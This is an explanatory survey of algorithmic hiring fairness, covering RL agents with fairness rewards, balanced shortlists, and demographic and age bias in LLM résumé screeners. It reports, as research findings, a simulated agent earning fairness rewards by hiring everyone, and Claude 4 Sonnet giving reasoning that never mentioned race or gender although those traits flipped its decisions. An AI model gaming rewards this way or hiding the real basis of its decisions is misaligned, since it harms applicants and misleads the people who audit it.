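| Performance earned, out of 46.5 | 29.4 | 12.2 |
| Equal opportunity shortfall | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Demographic parity shortfall | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Individual fairness shortfall | 83 | 30 |
| Consistency shortfall | 43 | 3 |

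Policies A and B are equally fair by the equal opportunity measure, but A gives similar applicants different decisions much more often. An employer who looked only at equal opportunity would choose A because it performs more than twice as well. Policy B nearly eliminates the inconsistent decisions and keeps about a quarter of the achievable performance. If the objectives had been combined into a single weighted sum, the weights would have determined the choice before anyone saw these figures.

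### Fairness by hiring everyone

An agent can earn a perfect score on several fairness rewards by hiring everybody. Men and women then have the same selection rate, both overall and among qualified applicants, and similar applicants get the same decision. Some of the learned policies seem to do this.

The clearest signs of universal hiring come from an experiment on biased rewards. Cimpean and colleagues made 70% of the applicants men and added 0.1 to the reward for men, while training the agent on performance, demographic parity and individual fairness. Five of the ten representative policies had a shortfall of exactly zero on demographic parity, equal opportunity and consistency. In each of the five, the gap in overall accuracy also equalled the gap in the share of hires who were qualified. Hiring every applicant produces this match, because both quantities then equal the share of applicants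 who are qualified.

The researchers found it counterintuitive that individual fairness improved when the reward was biased. A likely explanation is that the bonus made hiring the higher-reward choice more often. The agent would normally get more reward for rejecting a man with a goodness score of 0.45, but with the bonus it gets more for hiring him. Once the agent is hiring most men, hiring everyone else is an easy way to satisfy the fairness rewards. The researchers trained no agent on the biased reward alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much discrimination the fairness rewards prevented.

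The individual fairness reward also encourages uniform treatment through its formula. Averaged over all pairs of applicants, it is

reward = −1 + similarity − difference in hiring probability

The agent cannot change how similar two applicants are, so it can raise this reward only by making their hiring probabilities more equal. Doing so raises the reward just as much for two very different applicants as for two similar ones. Unlike Dwork and colleagues' rule, the reward does not allow hiring probabilities to differ more when applicants differ more, so it directly discourages selection on merit.

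### What the simulator knows and an employer does not

The simulator calculates a goodness score for every applicant, including those the agent rejects. The equal opportunity reward depends on these scores.

The performance reward depends on them too. After each rejection, the agent receives 0.5 − *G*, which reveals how good the applicant would have been. A real employer never learns this about the people it rejects, so an agent used in real hiring would learn more slowly. It could also keep rejecting applicants from a group it had underrated, as could the résumé screeners in Li and colleagues' study.

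Cimpean and colleagues suggest estimating the missing outcomes with a supervised model trained on past cases. If that model underestimated women, the agent could reject many qualified women and still earn the full equal opportunity reward.

### When a fairness rule harms the group it should help

In this simulation, the agent's decisions have no effect on later applicants' qualifications. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models decisions that do change people's prospects, using a bank that lends to two groups with different credit scores. In its simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points on average, and one who defaults loses 150. A loan therefore raises a person's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank needs at least an 80% chance of repayment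 to break even on average.

Suppose a minority group has 100 members. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The bank lends first to the members most likely to repay.

| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +10.50 |
| 40% | +14.25 |
| 60% | +6.75 |
| 80% | −0.75 |

A parity rule that raised the share of the minority group receiving loans to 40% would help that group. At 60%, the group's average score would still rise, but by less than with no rule. At 80%, it would fall. If the other group is much larger and the bank wants to lend to 80% of it, the cheapest way to equalise the rates is to lend to nearly 80% of the minority.

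Liu and colleagues tested two fairness criteria, demographic parity and equal opportunity, on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank was more cautious with everyone, and demographic parity did not lower that average. Equal opportunity did not lower it in either case, although the researchers prove that it can under other conditions.

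The model covers one round of lending. It assumes that people with the same score are equally likely to repay regardless of group, and that being refused a loan has no effect on average. The second assumption fits hiring poorly, because a rejected applicant loses income and experience. If each rejected person in the example lost 40 points, even people with a 50% chance of repaying would be better off with a loan, because they would lose 37.5 points on average.

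Liu and colleagues also find that parity is more likely to help when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group. Such underestimation may be common in employment. The retail managers, for example, underrated women's potential. Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank that knows the effects of each decision could maximise the group's improvement directly, subject to a limit on lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) points out that their analysis assumes these effects are known exactly, and proposes a method, partly based on reinforcement learning, that doesn't require this.

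### When a temporary rule leads to lasting equality

In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, Hu and Chen (2017) reach a more hopeful conclusion about parity. In their model, workers decide how much to invest in education, enter a first job and later move into a permanent labour market. Two groups have the same distribution of natural ability, but one has a worse reputation because fewer of its members have done well at work. Hu and Chen assume that a poor reputation makes education more costly for the group's next generation, for example because its members have fewer resources.

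If employers ignore group membership and set one educational standard, members of the disadvantaged group need more ability to reach it. Fewer are hired, the group's reputation stays low, and the inequality can persist indefinitely. Hu and Chen instead require employers to fill first jobs in proportion to each group's share of the population. Employers then set a lower educational standard for the disadvantaged group, and equally able people from both groups are hired. As more members of the disadvantaged group succeed, its reputation improves and education becomes easier to obtain. The two standards converge until employers would hire proportionally without the rule. Throughout, later employers can choose freely based on each worker's record.

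Hu and Chen prove that their model settles into this equal outcome. They also prove that, if demand for skilled workers is high enough that extra workers don't lower wages, the outcome leaves the disadvantaged group better off than under unconstrained hiring and no group worse off. Otherwise, some members of the advantaged group may be worse off. The proof depends on every employer of first-time workers following the rule and on success at work lowering the next generation's costs.

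Parity harms the disadvantaged group in one model and helps it in the other mainly because the models make different assumptions about what happens after selection. Liu and colleagues' borrowers have a fixed chance of success, while Hu and Chen's workers respond to better opportunities by investing more. People who expect to be selected anyway could instead make less effort. VentureBeat's *researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* describes a NeurIPS 2020 paper that found the same constraint can have opposite effects, depending on whether the "leg-up" or the loss of motivation is stronger.

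### Why one step can mislead

D'Amour and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers should simulate such systems over many rounds. Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, the toolkit they used, models decisions as a Markov decision process, in which each decision can change the population the next one faces. Google argues that comparing error rates may be enough in simple settings, but not where a system's decisions determine what data it collects or change the population it later faces. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists four simulated settings in the toolkit: lending, college admissions, vaccine allocation and monitoring sites for incidents.

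Even without feedback, a fairness rule can hold at every step and still fail over a longer period. Suppose an employer hires 50% of qualified men and women in a weak year and 90% in a strong one. If 80 qualified men and 20 qualified women apply in the weak year, and 20 men and 80 women in the strong year, the employer hires 58 of the 100 men and 82 of the 100 women. Equal opportunity holds in each year, but the hiring rates over the two years differ by 24 percentage points. An agent scored over a one-year window would earn the full fairness reward, but one scored over two years would be penalised for the same decisions.

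Measuring over a longer window still captures only the agent's decisions. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats long-term fairness as a separate requirement on the state of the population. In hiring, that could mean rewarding an agent for narrowing the gap between men's and women's qualifications over time, as well as for equal selection rates now. But *FairSense* (2025) cautions that simulated results are only as valid as the model of the environment. To train such an agent, an employer would need to know how being hired or rejected changes people's later careers, but its own records track only the people it hired.

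## Gender-balanced shortlists and who is then hired

Unlike the simulated agent in the previous section, most real screening tools pass a shortlist to a person, who decides whom to hire. Employers who want to hire more women often set a target for the shortlist, such as equal numbers of women and men, partly because US employment law prohibits quotas for hires. The shortlist's gender balance then serves as a proxy for the gender balance of hires, which also depends on the hiring manager's choices.

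### LinkedIn's representative ranking

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes an early large-scale system of this kind, used in LinkedIn Recruiter, a search tool for finding candidates. A machine-learning model scores everyone who matches a recruiter's search, and a separate step then reorders the results, taking gender into account.

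The target is the gender mix of all the candidates who matched the search, which may be far from even. If 40% of those candidates are women, the first five results should include two women and the first ten should include four. The system fills the list from the top. Whenever one gender is about to fall below its share, the system gives the next place to that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate.

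LinkedIn tested the system for three weeks in 2018 on a random half of its hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. The proportion of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The more under-represented gender in a search typically went from having about 77% of its proportional share of the first 100 places to about 99%. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly.

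This is good evidence that reordering did not put recruiters off. It doesn't show that women benefited, because Geyik and colleagues report neither messages by gender nor hires. Recruiters could have scrolled past the women and sent as many messages as before.

LinkedIn later separated this kind of balancing from its fairness standard for AI. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) explain that the company requires predictive parity of its candidate-ranking models, so a given score should mean the same thing for men and women. They treat representative reordering as a possible addition to the product, like notices that tell recruiters women are under-represented in a search. A model can therefore meet this standard without showing men and women in proportion.

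### A balanced list and an unbiased manager

Some employers go further than LinkedIn and shortlist equal numbers of men and women, even when most applicants are men. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) shows that this can fail to produce equal numbers of hires even when the hiring manager is unbiased.

In an invented example, 80 men and 20 women apply for two jobs, and the two groups are equally able. An algorithm scores everyone and shortlists the five best men and the five best women. The shortlist therefore contains the top 6% of the men and the top 25% of the women. If scores follow a bell curve, the shortlisted men average about 1.9 standard deviations above the typical applicant and the shortlisted women about 1.2.

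Suppose the manager would rank the candidates in the same order as the algorithm. The two best applicants, whatever their gender, would be on both the balanced list and an ordinary list of the ten highest scorers, so the manager would hire them either way. The balanced list therefore changes who gets an interview but not who gets a job, and on average 20% of hires are still women.

If the manager's judgement is unrelated to the algorithm's scores, all ten candidates have the same chance and half the hires are women. Most managers are probably somewhere between this case and full agreement with the algorithm. If a manager agrees with the algorithm on 40% of vacancies and uses unrelated criteria for the rest, women get 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 50%, or 38%, of the jobs.

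Parasurama and Ipeirotis describe this agreement with a correlation, θ, between the algorithm's scores and the manager's. In their model, the manager's average score for a group of shortlisted candidates is θ times the algorithm's average score. If θ is 0.43, the gap of 0.7 standard deviations in the example becomes 0.3 in the manager's scores. They prove that, when women are a minority of applicants, women's share of hires under a balanced shortlist falls as θ rises.

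### One stage and the whole process

The table shows the average result when the manager and the algorithm agree completely.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who are shortlisted | 5 of 80 (6.25%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.25 |
| Shortlisted candidates who are hired | 1.6 of 5 (32%) | 0.4 of 5 (8%) | 0.25 |
| Applicants who are hired | 1.6 of 80 (2%) | 0.4 of 20 (2%) | 1.00 |

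Every applicant starts with the same 2% chance of a job, even though the shortlist strongly favours women and the manager's choices strongly favour men. Someone who examined only the interviews might accuse the manager of discrimination. Parasurama and Ipeirotis warn about this mistake, which could also undermine trust in the shortlist policy.

Whether the balanced shortlist has failed depends on whether the employer wants men and women to have equal chances of being hired or wants to hire equal numbers of each. If the manager completely agrees with the algorithm, men and women have equal chances, but the firm hires unequal numbers of them. If the manager's judgement is unrelated to the algorithm's, the firm hires one man and one woman on average, but a woman has a 5% chance of being hired and a man has a 1.25% chance.

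### The estimated shortfall at eight firms

Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated the size of the effect from records of 799,108 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight American technology companies. A typical job had 233 applicants, of whom 36 passed the initial screening, seven passed the first interview and two received offers.

The records contain decisions but no scores, so Parasurama and Ipeirotis trained one model to predict from a résumé whether screeners would approve an applicant, and another to predict whether the hiring manager would. For each job, they calculated the correlation between the two models' scores and used it in their theoretical model to predict the effect of a balanced shortlist. The table gives their results for four types of job and for all jobs combined.

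| | Correlation | Women among applicants | Predicted share of women after the first interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and public relations | 0.35 | 35% | 44% |
| Customer service | 0.44 | 38% | 47% |
| Engineering | 0.45 | 23% | 36% |
| Finance | 0.49 | 35% | 45% |
| All jobs | 0.43 | 31% | 41% |

Balanced shortlists would close about half the gap between women's 31% share of applicants and 50%. Parasurama and Ipeirotis call this a modest improvement, though about a third more women would get past the first interview. They count these candidates as hires because they assume later stages are unbiased.

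The paper attributes the differences between types of job mainly to the correlation. A comparison across individual jobs supports a link, but the table suggests that the share of women among applicants matters more. Finance has a much higher correlation than legal and public relations work, yet both start with 35% women and end with almost the same share. Engineering ends with the smallest share of women because it starts with the smallest. The comparison based on the table is rough, since the correlations also include some jobs for which most applicants were women.

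The 41% is a prediction, because the study did not observe any firm balancing its shortlists. It may be too low, because both models read only résumés, while real managers also learn things in interviews that aren't on a résumé. This extra information would make their judgements less closely related to the screening scores than the estimates imply. But the prediction also assumes unbiased managers and equally able applicants. If women in the pool were less qualified on average, a balanced list would achieve less.

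### Screening for what the manager misses

Parasurama and Ipeirotis recommend screening on criteria that complement the manager's instead of copying them. A firm choosing between two equally accurate tools should pick the one that agrees less with its managers. Their theory predicts that this would also improve the quality of hires, because two assessments reveal more about a candidate when they draw on different information.

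Two good assessments can differ only so much. If the algorithm's scores and the manager's each have a correlation of 0.8 with true ability, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.28. To lower it further, a firm would have to make one of the assessments less accurate.

The version that Parasurama and Ipeirotis tested still shortlists equal numbers of men and women with high screening scores, but it also makes the manager's predicted scores for the two groups as similar as possible. In the invented example, it might replace a woman the manager would probably reject with one who scored slightly lower in screening but whom the manager would rate higher. The rule could also narrow the gap by shortlisting men the manager likes less, a form of levelling down.

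Of the seven screening methods compared in simulations, this method produced the highest share of women among hires. Requiring demographic parity in the shortlist slightly reduced women's share, because screeners at these firms had been approving women at a higher rate than men.

The simulations are an easier test than real hiring, however, because the simulated manager chooses candidates using the same predicted scores that the method uses to build the shortlist. The predictions about the manager are therefore always right. With real managers, the model ranked a candidate the manager had approved above one the manager had rejected only 68% of the time.

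The evidence on quality is weaker still. The researchers had no records of job performance, so they generated artificial quality scores with assumed correlations of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 to the screening and manager scores. The method reduced the average quality of hires only slightly, especially when the assumed correlations were low. But if neither score predicts quality well, choosing people with different scores can hardly lower quality much. An employer therefore can't use this result to judge how well the people it hired this way would perform.

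The method also assumes that managers' preferences are worth satisfying and will stay the same. If a manager rates women lower for career breaks, the method will tend to shortlist women who haven't taken one. Parasurama and Ipeirotis acknowledge that managers may expect a tool to imitate their decisions, and that balancing shortlists could make previously unbiased managers think less of the women on them.

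### When the person choosing has a preference

Two experiments examined how people choose from lists with different gender balances or rankings. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) asked more than 4,900 online workers to recommend four of eight fictional candidates to a friend, in an experiment covering 14 professions. The researchers gave each profile a male or female name at random, so the men and women were equally strong on average.

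When participants chose from a list of four men and four women, they showed no significant gender bias in ten professions. Half of the plumbers they recommended were women, although only 3.5% of American plumbers are women. They favoured women as nannies (58% of choices) and obstetrician-gynaecologists (60%), and slightly favoured men as urologists and dermatologists.

Changing the proportion of women on the shortlist did not remove the strongest preferences. The preference for female nannies and gynaecologists came mostly from female participants. In some other professions, men and women had opposite preferences that averaged out, so an employer with mostly male managers might get a different result from the same shortlist.

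These findings are compatible with the shortfall that Parasurama and Ipeirotis predict. Peng and colleagues balanced the candidates' strength as well as their numbers, whereas an employer with few female applicants has to go further down its ranking to find enough women. The experiment shows that people will often choose women in proportion to their numbers when the women are as strong as the men, but not what happens when the women are weaker.

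In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) used profiles from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Each of the 1,079 participants chose four people from each of three lists of ten. Some participants saw the original lists, which each had seven men and three women, and the others saw the same lists with the genders swapped. The researchers compared TaskRabbit's own order with a random order and with LinkedIn's reordering method. Given a target of 42% women, LinkedIn's method moved the three women in each original list to second, fourth and sixth place. The table gives the results for the original lists.

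| | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | LinkedIn's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women among first choices** | | | |
| Moving | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| **Women among all four choices** | | | |
| Moving | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

Reordering had a large effect on participants' first choices but a much smaller one on all four choices combined. Random order produced much of the same gain, so part of the benefit came from removing TaskRabbit's ranking, which had put most of the women near the bottom.

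Fair ranking raised women's share of those chosen more for moving jobs than for the other two jobs, although women were still chosen least often for moving. These figures support a narrower conclusion than the one Sühr and colleagues draw, which is that fair ranking helps less where employers prefer one gender, as with moving jobs. Fair ranking helped most when women had records similar to the men's but low rankings, and less when the men had completed far more tasks.

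Neither experiment involved a real hire. An online worker who spends a few minutes choosing among short profiles has less information and less at stake than a hiring manager.

### Evidence from real employers

None of these studies tracked whom an employer hired after balancing its shortlists. *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2023) cites a Bloomberg story about the nearest real case, a points scheme at Facebook. From 2016, Facebook gave its recruiters one point for each candidate hired and an extra point if the candidate added to the company's diversity. The engineers and managers who made the final decisions had no such incentive. Many of the candidates did not get offers, and recruiters went back to their usual methods.

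The scheme rewarded recruiters for a result that other people controlled, and it did not guarantee the candidates interviews, as a balanced shortlist would have. It is therefore better evidence about badly placed incentives than about balanced shortlists.

The support for balanced lists is mostly theoretical. Komiyama and Noda's model showed how a guaranteed interview can reveal skills that a prediction missed. Parasurama and Ipeirotis cite a 2018 model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which a similar rule leads a biased employer to hire more minority candidates and better candidates overall. They also cite a 2021 model by Fershtman and Pavan in which adding minority candidates can backfire if employers assess them less accurately.

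Chicago Booth describes research by Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh on algorithms with diversity constraints that can broaden both who is interviewed and who receives offers, with little downside. This addresses the weakness of balancing only the shortlist, but some employers may not be able to constrain offers. Parasurama and Ipeirotis consider a requirement to hire equal numbers of men and women to be a quota, which US law forbids.

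## Language models trained on human preferences as résumé screeners

An employer can screen applicants without using its own hiring records by pasting a job advert and a résumé into a general-purpose language model and asking whether to interview the person. The developer trained the model with rewards that mostly concerned the general quality of its answers, not who should get a job. In Wu and colleagues' hiring game, models formed biases from the results of their own hires, but a model's training can also make it biased from the first résumé it screens.

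### Learning from pairs of answers

Developers first train a base model on a huge amount of raw text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and often continues with learning from human preferences.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, set out the standard version of preference learning. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer a number *r* that accounts for these choices:

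P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If answers A and B have the same reward, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly. If A's reward is 2 points higher, it predicts that 88% will choose A. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

The language model is the policy, and a second round of training pushes it to maximise

average reward − *β* × distance from the starting model

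The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved. The penalty stops the policy from abandoning what it already does well in pursuit of reward. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*r*/*β*)

Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and A's reward is 2 points higher. With *β* at 1, the trained model gives A 88% of the time. With *β* at 0.5, the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weaker, and the trained model gives A 98% of the time.

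### Unbiased wording and unbiased decisions

Raters judge answers one prompt at a time, but bias in a hiring decision usually shows only when applicants are compared. If a model rejects a woman for "too little management experience", the answer may look reasonable. To see the bias, a rater would have to know that the model would have interviewed a man with the same résumé.

Suppose a starting model selects 50% of men and 40% of equally qualified women for interviews. Half of its explanations mention the applicant's gender, whatever the decision. Raters dislike this, so explanations that leave gender out score 2 points higher, but the raters have no consistent view on whom to interview. The table shows the effect of training with *β* = 1.

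| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that mention gender | 50% | 12% |
| Men interviewed | 50% | 50% |
| Women interviewed | 40% | 40% |

The model now sounds much fairer but makes the same decisions. A developer could avoid this by showing raters matched pairs of applicants, so the problem is what the raters compare, not preference learning itself.

There is good evidence that a model can give neutral explanations for biased decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined a setting where Claude 4 Sonnet chose to interview Black and female candidates 10–11% more often than white and male ones. For 63 résumés, changing the candidate's apparent race or gender reversed the decision. The model's written reasoning for these résumés never mentioned either characteristic, so an employer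 who checked it for signs of prejudice would have found none. The experiment doesn't show that preference learning caused the bias, which ran in the opposite direction to that in the invented example.

### Ten models before and after post-training

Testing a model before and after post-training is the most direct way to find out how that training affects its hiring decisions. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) did this in *Monocultural Biases* for ten open models from ten developers, including Google, Alibaba, IBM and Mistral.

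In each test, a model read a vacancy and two short profiles and chose which applicant to interview. The researchers generated the vacancies and profiles from data on real American jobs and careers. They made eight versions of one profile, changing the name to signal a Black or white man or woman and the graduation date to signal an age under 35 or over 45. The other profile stayed the same. With 76 occupations, ten tests for each, eight versions and 20 repetitions, each model made 121,600 choices before post-training and another 121,600 after it.

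Base models were about 2 percentage points less likely to choose an older applicant than a younger one with the same profile. In post-trained models, the gap was 3.6 points larger, at nearly 6 points. The gap widened in eight of the ten models and narrowed slightly in the other two, Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5. IBM's Granite 4 changed most, from no gap to a 10-point gap.

Post-training also made the models better at matching applicants to jobs. Bone and colleagues measured how closely each profile's job title, degree and skills resembled those in the vacancy. These measures explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models' choices. Race, gender and age together explained about 1.5% for both groups of models.

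The two changes may be connected. Five of the base models barely responded to applicants' skills, and a model that chooses almost at random can't show much bias. The age gap grew by an average of about 5 points among these five models, compared with about 2 points among the five that already took skills into account. Part of the increase may therefore come from models starting to use the information in a profile, including the graduation date.

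The age signal is also imperfect because the older and younger versions have the same current job title. The older applicant has therefore taken longer to reach it, and a model might count this as slow progress. A human recruiter could make the same inference, which would still put older applicants at a disadvantage.

### Applicants whom nearly every model rejects

In Wu and colleagues' game, the favoured villages varied between runs. Similar variation between employers' models would give applicants some protection against being rejected everywhere, but they have less protection when the models agree.

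Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival applicant more than half the time. The share of applicants excluded rose from 5.6% for base models to 17.3% for post-trained ones. It would have been about 1% if every model had chosen at random, and about 50% if all ten had agreed completely, because one applicant in each pair is always rejected.

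Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications. The average correlation between two models' choices, after averaging out the applicants' demographics, rose by 0.38, while the correlation between the models' demographic biases rose by only 0.09. But some applicants were excluded while others whose profiles differed only in demographics were not, and only bias can explain that.

| | Base models | Post-trained models |
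|---|---|---|
| All applicants excluded | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

Post-training raised the exclusion rate for every combination of race, gender and age. Afterward, rates differed mainly by age, averaging 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. The gap between the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio of their rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Whether post-training made exclusion more unequal therefore depends on whether the rates are compared by difference or by ratio.

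The term "excluded" also overstates the effect of losing to one rival for one job. A real applicant who loses to a stronger candidate at one firm may face weaker ones at the next. The result is better evidence that the models make similar choices than of how many people would be shut out of work.

### Which stage added the age bias

Post-training has several stages, and most developers publish only the finished model. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes intermediate versions of its OLMo models, so Bone and colleagues could test each stage. The first three rows of the table show how much each characteristic changed an applicant's chance of being chosen, in percentage points. The last row shows how strongly the choice depended on the match between the applicant's skills and the job.

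| | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older rather than younger | −5.1 | −10.1 | −9.4 | −9.3 |
| Female rather than male | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.3 | +2.4 |
| Black rather than white | +2.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Weight on skills | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.27 | 2.38 |

The age penalty doubled during supervised fine-tuning, when the model was imitating example answers. It then shrank slightly during preference training, which used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, hardly changed it.

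Reward learning therefore doesn't explain the increase in age bias in OLMo. Supervised fine-tuning also brought the largest improvement in the use of skills, so a developer could not simply drop that stage. These results come from one family of models and may not hold for others, whose developers use different examples and rewards.

### Audits that disagree about gender and race

Most audits of language models concern gender and race. Many copy an experiment in which economists send employers identical résumés under different names and count the replies.

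Studies disagree about whether GPT-3.5 favours women or men when screening résumés. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that it gave women higher scores than men. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) also found a preference for hiring women in older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But GPT-3.5 favoured men in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which tested 14 models.

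Two studies with other designs also found that models tended to favour men. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) asked models to choose between a man and a woman for real job vacancies in India. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested models that rank documents instead of answering questions.

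| | The model's task | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Score a résumé from 0 to 100 | Women; Black men did worse than white men |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Decide whether to hire, and separately set the pay | Women in hiring; men in pay, for most models |
| Gao and colleagues | Answer "yes" or "no" to an interview | GPT-3.5: men and white applicants; later models: women and Black applicants, or no gap |
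| Karvonen and Marks | Answer "yes" or "no", given details of the employer | Women and Black applicants |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Choose "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" from the job advert alone | Men, for most models |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Rank résumés against a job | Men and white applicants |

The two GPT-3.5 studies found gender gaps in opposite directions, which shows how much the design can matter. An and colleagues asked the model to score about 361,000 invented résumés, and women scored about half a point higher. Gao and colleagues gave it a structured profile and allowed only a one-word decision, and women were about 2 percentage points less likely to get an interview. Both gaps are small, and a different question might be enough to reverse either one. The two teams may also have used different versions of the model.

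The test with "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" gave much more extreme results. Mistral's model chose the woman for 1.4% of vacancies and Google's Gemma for 87.3%. The two candidates were equally qualified and had no résumés, so a model could only choose by gender, choose arbitrarily or refuse. This design reveals stereotypes well but probably exaggerates their effect when models screen full résumés. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also adjusted each model's threshold so that the model chose women half the time. The models still steered men and women towards different occupations, and most recommended women for lower-paid jobs.

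Wilson and Caliskan studied ranking models, which are a different kind of system from chat models. The trade publication HR Dive reports that the ranking models preferred names associated with white people in 85% of cases and women's names in 11%. These results don't contradict those for chat models, but an employer that buys "AI screening" may not know which kind it is getting.

The context in a prompt also affects bias. Karvonen and Marks instructed every model not to discriminate, which nearly eliminated the gaps in a simple test. When they added a company's name, location and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. They suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description of itself was responsible, but the bias remained when they removed it. An employer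 that tested a model on résumés alone could easily miss a bias that its own prompt produced.

Averages by race can hide differences between men and women. If the employer in the GPT-3.5 study hired everyone who scored at least 80, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to be hired than similar white men, white women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. The average difference between Black and white applicants was small because the results for Black men and women partly cancelled out. VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, by the same researchers, reports that other leading models also favour women and disadvantage Black men. Gao and colleagues report race gaps for men and women combined, so their figures could hide a similar penalty for Black men.

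All of these tests hold qualifications constant. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) instead used about 10,000 real applications with the names removed. The lowest impact ratio by race was below 0.8 for eight of nine language models, while no model's ratio by gender was below 0.85. Names can't explain these gaps, but the résumés differed, and the figures don't show how far the differences were relevant to the job. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a competing product that did better in the comparison.

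### Did post-training reverse the bias?

Gao and colleagues suggest that models since 2024 have tended to favour women and Black applicants because of developers' efforts to correct bias. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, who found slight preferences for women and non-white candidates, offer the same hypothesis in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025).

The comparison across generations is weak evidence for it, because Gao and colleagues had only one model from 2023, and the later models differ from that one in size, data and much else. Bone and colleagues' tests of models before and after post-training are more informative. On average, post-training moved the models towards Black applicants by 1.5 percentage points and towards female applicants by 1.1. But the shift on race came almost entirely from Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose base models had favoured white applicants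 by about 7 points and whose post-trained versions showed almost no gap. Without those two models, the shift on race was close to zero, and without Nvidia's Nemotron, the shift on gender was only half a point.

Post-training may therefore correct a large bias in some models but not affect all models consistently. Its effect on age was more consistent, and few audits test for age effects. Older workers are among those suing Workday, a supplier of screening software. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the company must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, gender and age.

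### Overt and covert prejudice

A model can reject openly prejudiced statements and still treat people differently when it infers their group from indirect cues. Researchers call open prejudice overt or explicit, and prejudice triggered by indirect cues covert or implicit. Post-training can reduce overt prejudice without removing covert prejudice.

An early and influential 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, as summarised by Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, found that the language models it tested were prejudiced against speakers of African American English and recommended them for less prestigious jobs. Dialect can suggest a speaker's race without anyone mentioning it. Those models are now old, so the study is better evidence that covert prejudice can occur than of how current screeners behave.

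In 2025, Bai and colleagues tested word associations in models that appeared unbiased when asked directly. Karvonen and Marks cite this work among studies that found implicit bias in word associations and simulated decisions. An association between a group and a word does not by itself show how a model would score a résumé.

*Aligned but Blind* (2025) proposes an explanation for why training might reduce explicit bias but increase implicit bias. It compares a base model with an aligned version, meaning one trained to behave in line with human values. The aligned model showed less explicit bias. In a test of implicit bias, the models had to assign the words "black" and "white" to negative items. An unbiased model would choose "black" about 50% of the time, but the base model did so 64.1% of the time and the aligned model 91.4%.

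The researchers argue that the aligned model treated the ambiguous words as colours, so it didn't detect that race might be involved and its safeguards had no effect. When the prompts included names associated with race, the figure fell to 38.5%. This supports their explanation but weakens the case that the 91.4% measures racial prejudice. If the model was processing the words as colours, it may have been repeating the common association of darkness with bad things.

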